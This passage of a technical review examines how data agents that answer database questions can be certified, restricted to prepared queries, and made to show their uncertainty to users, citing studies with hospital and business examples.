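Systems certified to a 10% error limit would have given users wrong answers to 17% to 20% of their questions, as judged by the experts. Labels based on the single database understated the risk for both models. Labels based on the suite were stricter, but they still understated the risk by 7 percentage points for XiYanSQL, while overstating it by 3 for Kwai-AutoSQL.

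The suite's labels were wrong in both directions. The experts rejected 18% and 15% of the answers the suite had accepted for the two models. They considered only about 37% and 36% of the answers it had rejected to be wrong. Overall, the suite agreed with the experts slightly less often than the single database did.

The comparison of risk levels was not in the plan the team fixed in advance, and it covers one run of two models. The result depends somewhat on how one counts answers to ambiguous questions, but expert-judged risk exceeded the reported risk by 6 to 12 percentage points under the nine methods the team tried, so the direction seems secure for these two models. The study tested four models, all derived from the Qwen family, and did not test the strongest current agents.

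Faulty labels could matter more for those agents. If 17.5% of reference queries are faulty and each fault leads to a wrong label, an agent that never makes a mistake would appear to have a 17.5% error rate. To meet a 10% limit on marginal risk, it would have to decline at least 7.5% of the questions, even though it would have answered them correctly.

### Scores that look better under their own labels

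The team also tested whether the choice of labels affects how well confidence seems to work. They calculated each agreement score twice, once grouping queries by their results on the single database and once by their results on the suite, then measured its AUROC under different labels. The table shows the results for self-consistency.

| AUROC of self-consistency | Single-database labels | Test-suite labels | Expert labels |
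|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B, grouped on single database | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B, grouped on test suite | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| XiYanSQL-32B, grouped on single database | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| XiYanSQL-32B, grouped on test suite | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The team tested four agreement scores on four models. In all 16 combinations, a score grouped on the single database did better with single-database labels, and a score grouped on the suite did better with suite labels. Scores based on token probabilities, which don't use grouping, did not follow this pattern.

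The potassium example suggests why. On a database without repeated tests, the two queries return the same number, so the samples seem to agree and the wrong query gets the label "right". The score and the label both miss the error, which makes the score look more accurate than it is.

This advantage disappears with expert labels. Self-consistency falls from 0.85 to 0.63 for Kwai-AutoSQL and is barely better than guessing for XiYanSQL. The drop is large, although the expert figures are not exactly comparable with the other columns because they cover one run and only the answers on which both experts agreed. Grouping on the suite helped Kwai-AutoSQL about as much under the expert labels as under the suite labels. For XiYanSQL, the gain was 0.083 under the suite labels but only 0.015 under the expert labels, which could be chance.

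Earlier comparisons that favour agreement among samples may therefore overstate its value when the same database was used both to group the samples and to label them. Voss's results on tables are less prone to this problem because the models answered directly from the table and the correct answers did not come from running a reference query.

### What a certificate should state

The Chongqing team recommends that a certificate identify both the labels used to set its threshold and the labels used to test it. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a certificate would need slightly more information. For the 199 questions from the start of this section, a usable certificate might read as follows.

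| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The limit and what it applies to | On average, at most 10% of all questions receive a wrong answer |
| Coverage and selective risk | The agent answered 64% of the test questions, and 15% of those answers were wrong |
| The strength of the promise | The limit is an average over possible calibration sets, so this threshold may exceed it |
| The calibration questions | 199 questions that ward staff asked in September and October 2026 |
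| The labels | Two analysts ran and judged every query separately, and a third settled disagreements |
| When it lapses | After any change to the model, the prompt or the schema, and after three months in any case |

A certificate that gives only the marginal limit would omit the selective risk in the second row. If the labels come from a benchmark instead of analysts, the certificate should also give the results of an expert check on a sample of them, including answers labelled right. Checking only the rejected answers can make a system look better but never worse. When the Chongqing team corrected only the suite's rejections, the certificates appeared safer than promised, but the experts' review of accepted answers reversed that finding.

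A hospital can avoid reference queries by having analysts judge the agent's answers to the hospital's own questions. This is slow, but a few hundred answers are enough for a 10% limit on marginal risk. Much stricter limits would need more labels and better ones. The two experts in Chongqing disagreed on 2% of the answers, so even careful human labels could hardly support a 1% limit.

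## Systems that let the model choose the question but not compute the value

Every method so far lets the model write any query and then estimates whether to trust the result. An operator can instead limit the system to questions with prepared queries. The system declines any other question because it has no query to run, so it doesn't need a confidence estimate. Wu calls this structural abstention, as opposed to the statistical abstention of confidence thresholds and conformal methods.

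### An early version with a proof

The idea is older than language models. *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz, 2003) describes a program called Precise that answers only "semantically tractable" questions. Precise builds a dictionary from the names of tables and columns, the stored values and their synonyms. A question is tractable if it contains a question word such as "what" and all its other words, apart from fillers such as "the", match distinct parts of the database consistently. For example, a word for a column has to go with a value from that column.

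In "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?", HP could be an employer or a type of computer. Unix can only be a type of computer, so Precise interprets HP as the employer. If two readings remain and lead to different queries, it prompts the user to choose. If no reading fits, it prompts the user to rephrase.

Popescu and colleagues proved that Precise finds every valid reading of a tractable question and no invalid ones. On three databases with several hundred questions each, 77.5% to 97% of the questions were tractable, and Precise made no mistakes on them. It also made no mistakes on new questions from graduate students, while another system that had learned from examples became less accurate.

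The drawback is that Precise declines any question with a word missing from its dictionary. It could not handle a question about the neighborhoods of Chicago because "neighborhood" was not in its dictionary. It would decline the penicillin question for the same reason, since nothing in the hospital database matches "allergic".

### Wu's design, step by step

Wu puts a language model in front of queries that people have written. The model can influence which question the system answers, but never the value the system returns.

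An analyst first writes a set of templates, each pairing a question that contains blanks with a fixed query. One of the hospital's templates might be "How many patients had a {test} result above {limit} {unit} from a sample taken in {month}?"

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)
FROM lab_results
WHERE test_name = {test}
  AND value > {limit}
  AND unit = {unit}
  AND taken_on BETWEEN {first_day} AND {last_day};
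```

Suppose the doctor types "patients with high potassium in March".

1. **Interpret.** A language model picks out the test and the month. It leaves the limit blank, because it must not guess what "high" means.
2. **Ask.** The model asks what level counts as high, and the doctor replies "above 6.0 mmol/L". A badly chosen question at this step wastes time but cannot change a number.
3. **Match.** Ordinary software compares these details with the templates. It returns a completed question or reports a failure, and never settles for an approximate match.
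4. **Confirm.** The system shows the completed question, and the doctor approves it.
5. **Compile.** Software fills in the blanks in the fixed query, and the database returns 3.

A model may then word the reply, although it would be safer for software to insert the number, since a model could copy it wrongly. The model never writes `COUNT(*)`, because the analyst decided how to count when writing the template.

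For the penicillin question, matching fails because no template has a blank for an allergy, so the system lists the closest questions it can answer. This safeguard still depends on the model passing on the whole request. If it dropped the allergy and passed on only "how many patients", a template might match, and the doctor would have to notice the omission at the confirmation step.

The design can also identify some questions that seem clear but aren't. In the retail system that Wu describes, a shop could belong to both the premium and the standard class, so adding up sales for the two classes would count some shops' sales twice. The system detected the overlap and asked the user to choose one class.

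### What the design guarantees

The same confirmed question always produces the same query, so an auditor can reconstruct the query behind any answer without a record of what the model did.

The answer can still be wrong. If the analyst wrote `COUNT(*)` in the template, every doctor who asks the question gets 5. Even a correct template misses any high readings that the laboratory stores as nulls. A doctor who wants the results reported in March may also approve a question about samples taken in March without noticing the difference. Wu acknowledges that a badly written template is a silent bug, so the claim that the system fails only by visibly declining to answer requires correct templates and data.

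The guarantee also applies only after the model has chosen the question. Omni, which sells an analytics product that forces queries through prepared definitions, reports that its agent gave the same answer in both of two runs on 96 of 100 questions, while the next-best alternatives changed 30 answers. Omni's agent probably changed four answers because the model can still translate the same words into a different request.

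The retail system, which Wu led at Apple, ran there for about two years with a few thousand templates. The case study gives no figures for accuracy, speed or use, so it shows that the design can work in production but not how well. The team never recorded how often the system answered, asked for details or declined. Wu knows of no study that compares how often users notice errors in this kind of system with how often they notice them when a model writes the queries.

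The company eventually moved to an agent that looks up names with tools and writes its own SQL. This gave up the central rule, because a model that writes `COUNT(*)` determines the value just as much as one that does the sum itself. Wu considers the agent consistent with the design because the database still does the arithmetic, but Wu's comparison lists "fluent wrong answer" as the way such an agent fails.

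### Twenty-one ways to query a biological database

The Pistoia Alliance, a group of life-science organisations, compared fixed templates with freer methods. In *Natural language querying of biological databases with large language models*, Makarov, Stroganov and colleagues (2026) tested 21 strategies on Open Targets, a database researchers use to find and check targets for new drugs. They used five models, all now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Mistral model.

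| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Simply asking the model for a query | Failed on almost all complex questions, even with the full schema |
| Fixed templates | 100% accuracy |
| Several agents that challenge each other and consult the user | 83–98% on complex questions with o1, the best model |

Templates were the most accurate, but moving them to another data source takes substantial human work. The agents needed no templates and no prior knowledge of how the data were organised, though their 83–98% includes help from a user. Makarov and colleagues therefore consider a combination the best balance of accuracy and flexibility. Agents plan the search, so the system can handle questions nobody prepared for, and fixed database calls handle simple lookups, which leaves the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

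The largest remaining source of error was recognising names, such as knowing that "ALS" means amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Templates have the same weakness when a model fills in the blanks. The Pistoia Alliance's *Large Language Models in Life Sciences* project also found that models sometimes skipped the database and answered from memory. Requiring every value to come from a query prevents this. It also stops a model that remembers the right answer from appearing, in tests, to have queried the data correctly.

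### Definitions instead of whole questions

Writing a template for every question takes a lot of work, so many companies instead define each measure once, along with the ways users may break it down. The hospital could define "patients with a high result" as a count of distinct patients by sample date, then let the model choose the test, the ward and the month. These definitions form a semantic layer, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* describes as a formal mapping between the users' concepts and the database schema.

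Such definitions can restrict the model or only inform it. In dbt Labs' product (dbt Labs, 2026), the model picks a measure and a breakdown, and fixed software writes the query. A question outside the definitions gets no answer. In other systems, the definitions are only text in the prompt, and the model still writes the SQL. Including the definitions can improve accuracy, but this is not structural abstention because the model can ignore them.

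In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) had three models answer 100 questions about a retail database, with and without a short document that explained its measures and conventions. With the document, accuracy rose from 46–51% to about 68% for all three models, so nearly a third of the answers were still wrong. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells a semantic layer.

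They also summarise a test by dbt Labs in which the software, a semantic layer, wrote the query. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 100% this way, compared with 84.1% when it wrote its own SQL. Failures with the semantic layer were usually refusals, whereas a model writing SQL usually failed by giving a confident wrong number. For a reader who can't check the query, that difference may matter more than the gain in accuracy.

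### The test on 107 business questions

*Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports the largest gain. It tests an agent on 107 questions that staff at one company had asked about sales, marketing and customers. The agent queried a frozen copy of the company's data, and only the background information in its prompt changed between setups. Software compared each answer with one that the team had checked against a trusted dashboard.

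| Information given to the agent | All 107 questions | 61 questions that need a join |
|---|---|---|
| Table definitions only | 32% | 11% |
| Documentation, hand-written definitions or a formal map of business concepts | At most 44% | At most 18% |
| Metric definitions extracted from analysts' past queries | 83% | 82% |

One question was how much potential business a conference had influenced. With only the table definitions, the agent gave a figure 4.4 times too high. It counted the same customers repeatedly, along with deals that predated the conference and people who had registered but not attended. The marketing team knew the rules for excluding these, but they were not in the tables. The analysts' past queries included such rules, which is probably why the queries helped so much more than descriptions of the columns. Definitions written as SQL also did better (84%) than the same logic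 in English (75%).

Sikaria has a commercial interest in this result. Sikaria has written for the blog of Atlan, which has a product that turns dashboards and past SQL into tests for agents, according to AI Engineer's *Atlan* profile. Atlan's co-founder also started the newsletter that published the test, according to Atlan's *Prukalpa Sankar* profile.

The test's design may also favour past queries. Many of the questions came from dashboards and requests to analysts, so the query log probably contained close matches for some of them. That is realistic for questions that recur, but the result is weaker evidence about new ones. The agent still wrote its own SQL, so the test measures the effect of giving it better information, not of restricting it. The test also counts a refusal as a miss, so the 17% of questions without a right answer could be harmless refusals, silent errors or a mixture.

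### Results from outside the vendors

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tested both approaches at Cox Automotive, a company in the car industry. Pillai built the system being tested but was not selling a semantic layer. The system lets the model write SQL, then checks the query against approved definitions, joins, conditions and access rules. If the query breaks a rule, the model has to fix it or decline. One check catches the same kind of mistake as in the potassium example, by rejecting a query that counts the lines on repair orders instead of the orders.

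On 40 questions about real US vehicle-safety data, with reference queries written by hand, Claude Opus 4.8 did as follows.

| | Right results | Left out a required condition | Broke an access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 65% | 73% | 33% |
| Definitions in the prompt | 68% | 0% | 33% |
| Definitions, access rules and enforced checks | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In repeat runs, the full system scored 97%. The comparison exaggerates the value of enforcement, because only the full system received the access rules in its prompt. In a similar test on invented data, the checks sent back queries for just 9 of 82 questions, so most of the improvement there must have come from the extra information. The zero violation counts also partly follow from the method, since Pillai used the same checks to enforce the rules and to count violations.

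On harder questions, no query from any of the four models broke an access rule or left out a required condition. But Opus 4.8 made up a formula for year-over-year change in all three runs, although nobody had defined that measure. The software did not check for undefined measures and relied on the model to recognise them. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, broke none of the enforced rules, but only 25% of its results were correct. In the test on invented data, the full system used about five times as many tokens as the schema-only version.

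Patel, Jha and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Stanford (2026), in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, report raising an agent's score without hand-written definitions. They had GPT-5.6 Sol study a set of databases and 12 sample questions, then write notes for itself. Notes aimed at accuracy raised its score on other questions by 19 percentage points. Much longer notes about the schema slightly lowered its score, possibly because the agent relied on them too heavily.

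### Whether stronger models make the restriction unnecessary

Patel and colleagues also provide the best evidence that hand-built structure loses its value as models improve. With o3, a model from early 2025, a specialised data agent beat a general coding agent on one of two benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, the general agent was clearly better on both. The specialised agents still let a model write queries, so this is evidence against elaborate workflows but not against fixed templates.

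Over 60% of the newer model's remaining failures came from misunderstanding the task, choosing the wrong data or linking records incorrectly. A stronger model can write better SQL, but it can't identify which column a hospital stopped filling in unless the data or a document shows it. ClickHouse, a database company, tested 28 models on 201 real questions from its staff, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, got 76.6% right. However, dbt Labs' *What data agent benchmarks do and don't tell us* reports that models writing their own SQL improved substantially in its 2026 test, so the advantage of the company's product is shrinking.

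The reliability score gives a way to compare the two approaches. Suppose templates cover 60% of answerable questions and always return the right answer. The system declines the rest and scores 0.6. An agent that answers every question with accuracy a scores a − c(1 − a), so the templates win when

c > (a − 0.6) / (1 − a).

| Accuracy of the unrestricted agent | Templates win when c is above |
|---|---|
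| 76.6% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 7 |
| 99% | 39 |

Stronger models therefore weaken the case for the restriction, but only as far as they are accurate on the operator's own database. If the model is 76.6% accurate, templates would score higher even if a wrong answer cancelled out less than one right answer. The 60% coverage figure is invented, so a hospital would have to measure its own. Wu recommends the design only where users can't check the query, the same kinds of question recur and errors do more harm than refusals. A researcher who reads SQL and keeps asking new questions would be better off with an unrestricted agent.

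Upkeep is another drawback of fixed queries. Wu says the first few hundred templates provide most of the coverage, and each additional one adds less. In Sikaria's test, the hand-built setups took about 160 hours and scored near the bottom. Extracting definitions from past queries takes less work, but it can copy the analysts' old mistakes.

Definitions then go out of date. Anthropic, describing its own data agent, lists stale definitions and schemas among the main causes of subtly wrong answers. If the hospital's laboratory renamed its potassium test, the template would return 0 to every doctor, whereas an agent might investigate the zero and find the new name. The hospital would need to rerun its templates against known answers after every such change, though a single correction to a template would fix the answer for everyone.

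### Mixed designs

An operator can choose to restrict only part of the model's work. *TogoMCP* (2026), a system for querying about 60 life-science databases, uses fixed calls to convert names into database identifiers, then lets a model write the query. The fixed calls target the largest source of error in the Pistoia study. On 50 biological questions, the system did much better than a model without these aids, although its descriptions of each database contributed more than any other component. In Pillai's system, by contrast, a model writes the whole query and software enforces the rules afterwards.

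Wu proposes sending a question to a fixed query if it matches a template and to an agent if it doesn't. The potassium count would use the template, while a question about which wards repeat tests most often might go to the agent. Choosing by template match requires no confidence score, but the agent's answers do need one, and users have to be able to tell whether an answer came from the fixed query or the agent.

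The agent would also be left with rare and probably harder questions, because templates would handle the common ones. Its accuracy across all questions would be a poor guide to its accuracy on these, so a hospital should set the agent's confidence threshold using only questions that match no template.

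## How confidence is communicated to users

Estimating confidence is a separate problem from conveying it to the user. Suppose a doctor asks an agent how many patients had a potassium above 6.0 in March, and the software around the agent estimates that its answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the screen shows only "Five patients had a potassium above 6.0 in March", the doctor doesn't learn how uncertain that count is.

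### Ways to show doubt

An interface can show confidence as a number or as a phrase such as "I'm not sure", or highlight the doubtful part of an answer. It can restate the question that the query answered, show the query and the rows behind the result, or give several readings of the question with a result for each. It can also refuse to answer and give the reason.

Suppose the agent has made its usual mistake and counted tests. Four of these forms would look like this:

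| Form | What the doctor sees | What the doctor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Five patients. Confidence: 60%." | Nothing about the count, only whether it deserves a second look |
| Restated question | "Number of potassium results above 6.0 mmol/L, samples taken 1–31 March: 5" | Whether the query counted the right thing (the doctor asked about patients, not results) |
| Query and source rows | "5", with the SQL and the five rows, three of them for patient 101 | Whether each row belongs in the count, and whether any patient appears twice |
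| Competing readings | "Counting each patient once: 3. Counting every high result: 5." | Which of the two the doctor meant |

The restated question helps only if software derives it from the database query. If a model paraphrased the doctor's own words instead, it would write "number of patients" above the 5 and hide the mistake.

Source rows show what the query included but not what it left out, so the doctor would not notice high readings that the laboratory had stored as nulls. Users also cannot check 40,000 rows by eye. Presenting alternative interpretations of the question helps only if the correct one is among them.

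### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. They used answers from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's normal explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own confidence.

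The models' confidence, taken from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, a little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers lowered their confidence estimates when an answer began with "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure". But longer explanations raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a phrase stating certainty.

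The team then kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's real confidence. In that subset, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting errors for all three models. This only simulates a system that always matches its phrase to its confidence, since nobody used one, but it suggests that software with a confidence estimate should choose the opening phrase itself and keep the rest short.

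### Numbers, phrases and highlights

In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

People disagree about what confidence percentages measure, even though numbers look more exact. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, about percentages and labels such as "high confidence". Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the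 interview.

An interface could avoid some of this confusion by spelling the number out: "Of 100 past answers with this score, about 60 were right." To make that claim, the operator must have checked some past answers.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. They compared several displays of confidence and sources with no display. The displays had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, and the effect vanished once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the display. In a hospital, though, the doctor may never learn whether the count was right, so the display's effect could last.

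Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and each of the others saw one of three displays:

- a single score for the whole answer, drawn as a bar
- a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, with a score for each
- a heat map that shaded each word more darkly the less probable the model had found it

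The heat map made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays did not, and they made people less sure of their own answers. The diagram also led people to search the web less and open fewer links, apparently because they studied the diagram instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, although the questions may have been too hard for any display to help.

Word highlighting would probably do even worse on database answers. When the agent writes "Five patients had a potassium above 6.0", it copies the number from the query result, so the model gives that word a probability close to 1. The uncertainty was several steps earlier, at `COUNT(*)` in the query. An interface that highlights uncertain words should therefore highlight the query, or the part of the restated question that came from the uncertain clause.

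### Why a score can change trust but not decisions

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy on an older kind of AI system. In that experiment, confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's accuracy but did not improve people's decisions. Among answers with similar confidence scores, people could not tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

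Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, 60 with 95% confidence and 40 with 70%, and both figures are accurate. Then 57 of the first group and 28 of the second are right, 85 in all. A doctor who knows the scores but has no other information can do no better than accept every answer, because rejecting the 40 lower-confidence answers would avoid 12 errors but discard 28 right answers.

Suppose an analyst has time to check 40 answers and fixes every error found. If the analyst checks the 40 answers that the confidence score marks as doubtful, the number of correct answers rises from 85 to 97. If the analyst picks 40 at random, it rises to about 91. Using the score roughly doubles the number of errors fixed, provided someone is able to check the answers.

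Users who distrust a model but lack that ability can end up with less accurate answers. In the multiple-choice part of the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people gave their own answer after reading the model's. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

A displayed score should come with a way to act on it, such as a button that sends the query to an analyst or a rule against recalling patients based on a count with a confidence score below 90%. The system can instead withhold doubtful answers, but this can also remove many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a scenario in which withholding answers based on a well-calibrated score cuts the error rate from 25% to 5% but discards more than half of the correct answers. If a hospital has an analyst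 on call, it may be better to show some of the doubtful answers and mark them as unchecked.

### Explanations and sources

Models usually explain their answers, even when not asked to. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong answers. In the study, 308 people each answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. The AI's replies included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

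The first two rows below are the published results. The other two are calculated from them.

| Share of participants' answers that were right | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Overall, with an AI that is right half the time | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |
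| Overall, with an AI that is right 95% of the time | 65% | 75% | 71% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, although they still accepted 68% of the wrong ones. The best display depends on how accurate the AI is. In the last row, explanations beat sources because there are few errors left to catch, and all four displays fall well short of the 95% that people would score by accepting every answer. The projection is rough because the team had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, and people might behave differently with a better AI. Even so, it suggests that counting the errors a display exposes is not enough to judge it.

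Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When participants were given a wrong answer, they ended up right 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they did not. Participants chose whether to open sources, so some of that difference may reflect differences between the people who did and those who didn't.

Visible contradictions helped people more. Some wrong answers came with an explanation that contradicted the conclusion. For example, one said that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's people, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right on 30% of these, compared with 17% when a wrong answer had a consistent explanation. A database interface could make such contradictions easier to see, for example by showing the answer "five patients" directly above a list of only three patient numbers.

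Palod and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation. They gave five groups of 25 people difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew the school subjects but mostly could not solve the problems.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
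| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Two formats, the summary and the arguments for and against, did better than no explanation in both columns. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. The paper also concludes that reasoning and one-sided explanations create false trust, but its figures barely support this. It measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest (47%) when people saw no explanation.

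A display that makes people trust an AI less may not change how they use its output. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers edit AI-written summaries of scientific papers. One interface gave ordinary citations, and the other broke each answer into claims and marked those that the papers did not support. Participants trusted the AI less with the detailed interface but kept about as much of its text. They found checking tiring and had little time, and time is usually short on a hospital ward too.

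### People judging database answers

All the experiments so far in this section used questions with answers in text, and their results may not carry over to data agents. Someone reading about Brazil's population has some general knowledge to check the answer against and can open a web page. A doctor given a patient count of "5" may have neither, though a rough sense of how many such patients the ward sees would help. Source rows also differ from links because they are the records being counted. None of the database experiments below tested a confidence score, so its effect there is unknown.

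People who know SQL can still miss errors in a generated query. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 people who knew SQL the same 12 BIRD questions. Ten wrote their own queries, and ten used a commercial tool built on GPT-4o that showed its SQL and let them edit it. The tool cut the time per question by 31%, but its users answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one participant whose tool kept timing out.

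Of the 65 wrong answers from people using the tool, 34 looked plausible. When asked how many authors were named Adam, four of the ten users submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it included Abigail Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. A list of the matching names beside the count would have made the error easy to spot. Users' positive remarks while working did not reliably predict a right answer.

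*How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied people using much newer models. Sixteen participants, half with less than a year of SQL experience, tried to repair difficult queries that ran but returned the wrong rows, with 20 minutes for each query. They could use ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 on three tasks and only a search engine on one.

| | Search engine only | With ChatGPT |
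|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 5 of 16 | 32 of 43 |
| Finished tasks with a right query | 1 of 5 | 23 of 32 |
| Right answers to questions testing comprehension | 3 of 4 | 14 of 24 |

ChatGPT clearly helped people finish repairing queries, but in nine of 32 cases they submitted a query that was still wrong. Most participants checked their work by tracing the query clause by clause and looking at the output. GPT-5.4 alone succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on the same repairs, which was better than people working with the model. One likely reason is that participants often gave it too little information. Of 60 prompts that involved SQL, 33 included neither the task nor the schema. Some participants left these out on purpose because they wanted a hint, not a solution.

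These participants also had an advantage that a doctor lacks, because they knew from the start that the query was wrong.

People who cannot read SQL can still judge a query if the interface translates it into plain English. *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (Berant, Deutch and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test in which 35 online workers chose among seven candidate queries for each question, or marked all seven as wrong. The interface used fixed rules to turn each query into an English sentence, and highlighted the table cells the query used. The workers made the right choice 78% of the time. They picked a correct query for 44.6% of the questions, while the system's first choice was correct for 37.1%. The highest possible score was 56%, because the other questions had no correct candidate. In a separate comparison, adding the highlights to the sentences cut the average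 working time by 34% without changing accuracy.

*SQLucid* (2024) goes further and lets users inspect and correct each step. For the faulty potassium query, the explanation would read roughly as follows:

1. In table lab_results.
2. Keep the records where the test is potassium, the value is above 6.0 and the sample date is in March.
3. Return the number of records.

Clicking step 2 would show the five rows. A doctor who noticed that patient 101 appeared three times could change step 3 to "the number of different patients", and the system would rewrite the query.

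Thirty people tried SQLucid and two older systems, with eight tasks for each. Half of them had never used SQL. Of the tasks they finished with SQLucid, 85% ended with a correct query, compared with 67% and 56% for the older systems. In the remaining cases, people had accepted a wrong query as right. With SQLucid, those who had never used SQL solved an average of 5.4 of the eight tasks, and the experts 5.9. This is the best evidence that people who don't know SQL can catch a silent error. But SQLucid's first query was right only 48% of the time, so users had good reason to check it closely. If an agent were right 97% of the time, a user would meet an error about once in 33 questions, and might stop opening the steps long before meeting one.

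*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) compared three interfaces of this kind with editing the SQL directly, in a study of 26 people. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that none made a significant difference to accuracy or speed, and that a chat that asked users about doubtful parts of the query often introduced new errors. SQLucid later outperformed two of the three, both older systems.

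Showing results next to competing queries also helps people who do not know SQL judge between them. In *Duoquest* (2020), these users chose between candidate queries by scanning the conditions and looking at a sample of each result. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) displays the possible readings of a question and lets the user narrow them down. In a study with 12 participants, it helped people discover readings they had not thought of. A clarifying question can reveal new readings too, but a user who sees that one reading returns 3 and another returns 5 also learns how much the choice matters. If both return 3, the user does not need to choose between them for the present purpose.

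### What a refusal should contain

A refusal should let the reader carry on with the work. For the question about penicillin allergies, it could read:

> This database does not record allergies, so it cannot show how many of these patients are allergic to penicillin. It holds data on patients, admissions and laboratory results. You can list the three patients here and look up their allergies in the prescribing system. The pharmacy data desk can help with access.

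When the agent declines to answer a doctor's question, it first states what is missing, so the doctor doesn't keep rewording the question and can object if the data is there in another form. For example, if the agent declines to count patients over 65 because the table has no age column, the doctor can point out that the table includes birth dates.

Before the agent offers an alternative, software should check it against the schema or a list of approved questions to confirm that the agent can do it. The contact should come from a list that the hospital maintains, because a model could invent a plausible department.

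The wording of a refusal should depend on the reason for it. If the question is vague, the agent should ask for the missing detail. If the agent has an answer but its confidence is below the limit, it should say so and offer to send the query to an analyst. It should not include the answer, even hedged as "but it may be 5", because a busy user will probably use the number anyway, which defeats the purpose of refusing. The analyst does need the number, along with the query and the reason for doubt.

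Refusals based on access rules need the most careful wording, because a reply such as "You may not see this patient's psychiatric admission" reveals that the admission happened. The reply should be the same whether or not the record exists.

### When the reader is another program

A data agent's answer may go to a dashboard, an alert system or a second agent that writes a report. These programs need the same information as a person, but in separate fields, because a program that reads only the number will miss a "probably" in the sentence around it. A corrected potassium answer might travel like this:

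```json
{
  "status": "answered",
  "value": 3,
  "counts": "distinct patients",
  "reading": "potassium > 6.0 mmol/L, taken 2026-03-01 to 2026-03-31",
  "confidence": 0.86,
  "confidence_checked_on": "ward questions, expert labels, October 2026",
  "query_id": "q-48213",
  "data_as_of": "2026-12-04T06:00"
}
```

The status field keeps a refusal from being treated as a number. Suppose a dashboard adds up the counts from five wards and the agent declined to answer for one. Whether the refusal is returned as 0 or as null, the total is too low and no error message appears, because SQL's SUM skips nulls. The dashboard should show that one ward is missing.

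The agent should pass on the probability that its answer is correct, not just whether the answer is good enough, because each receiving program needs its own threshold. A confidence of 0.86 is high enough for a monthly chart where one wrong answer offsets the value of one right answer, but too low for an alert where one wrong answer offsets the value of nine.

Confidence also changes when a program combines answers. If a report has 20 figures, each 97% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 54%. A reader who sees 97% beside every figure could easily assume that the whole report is almost certainly correct.

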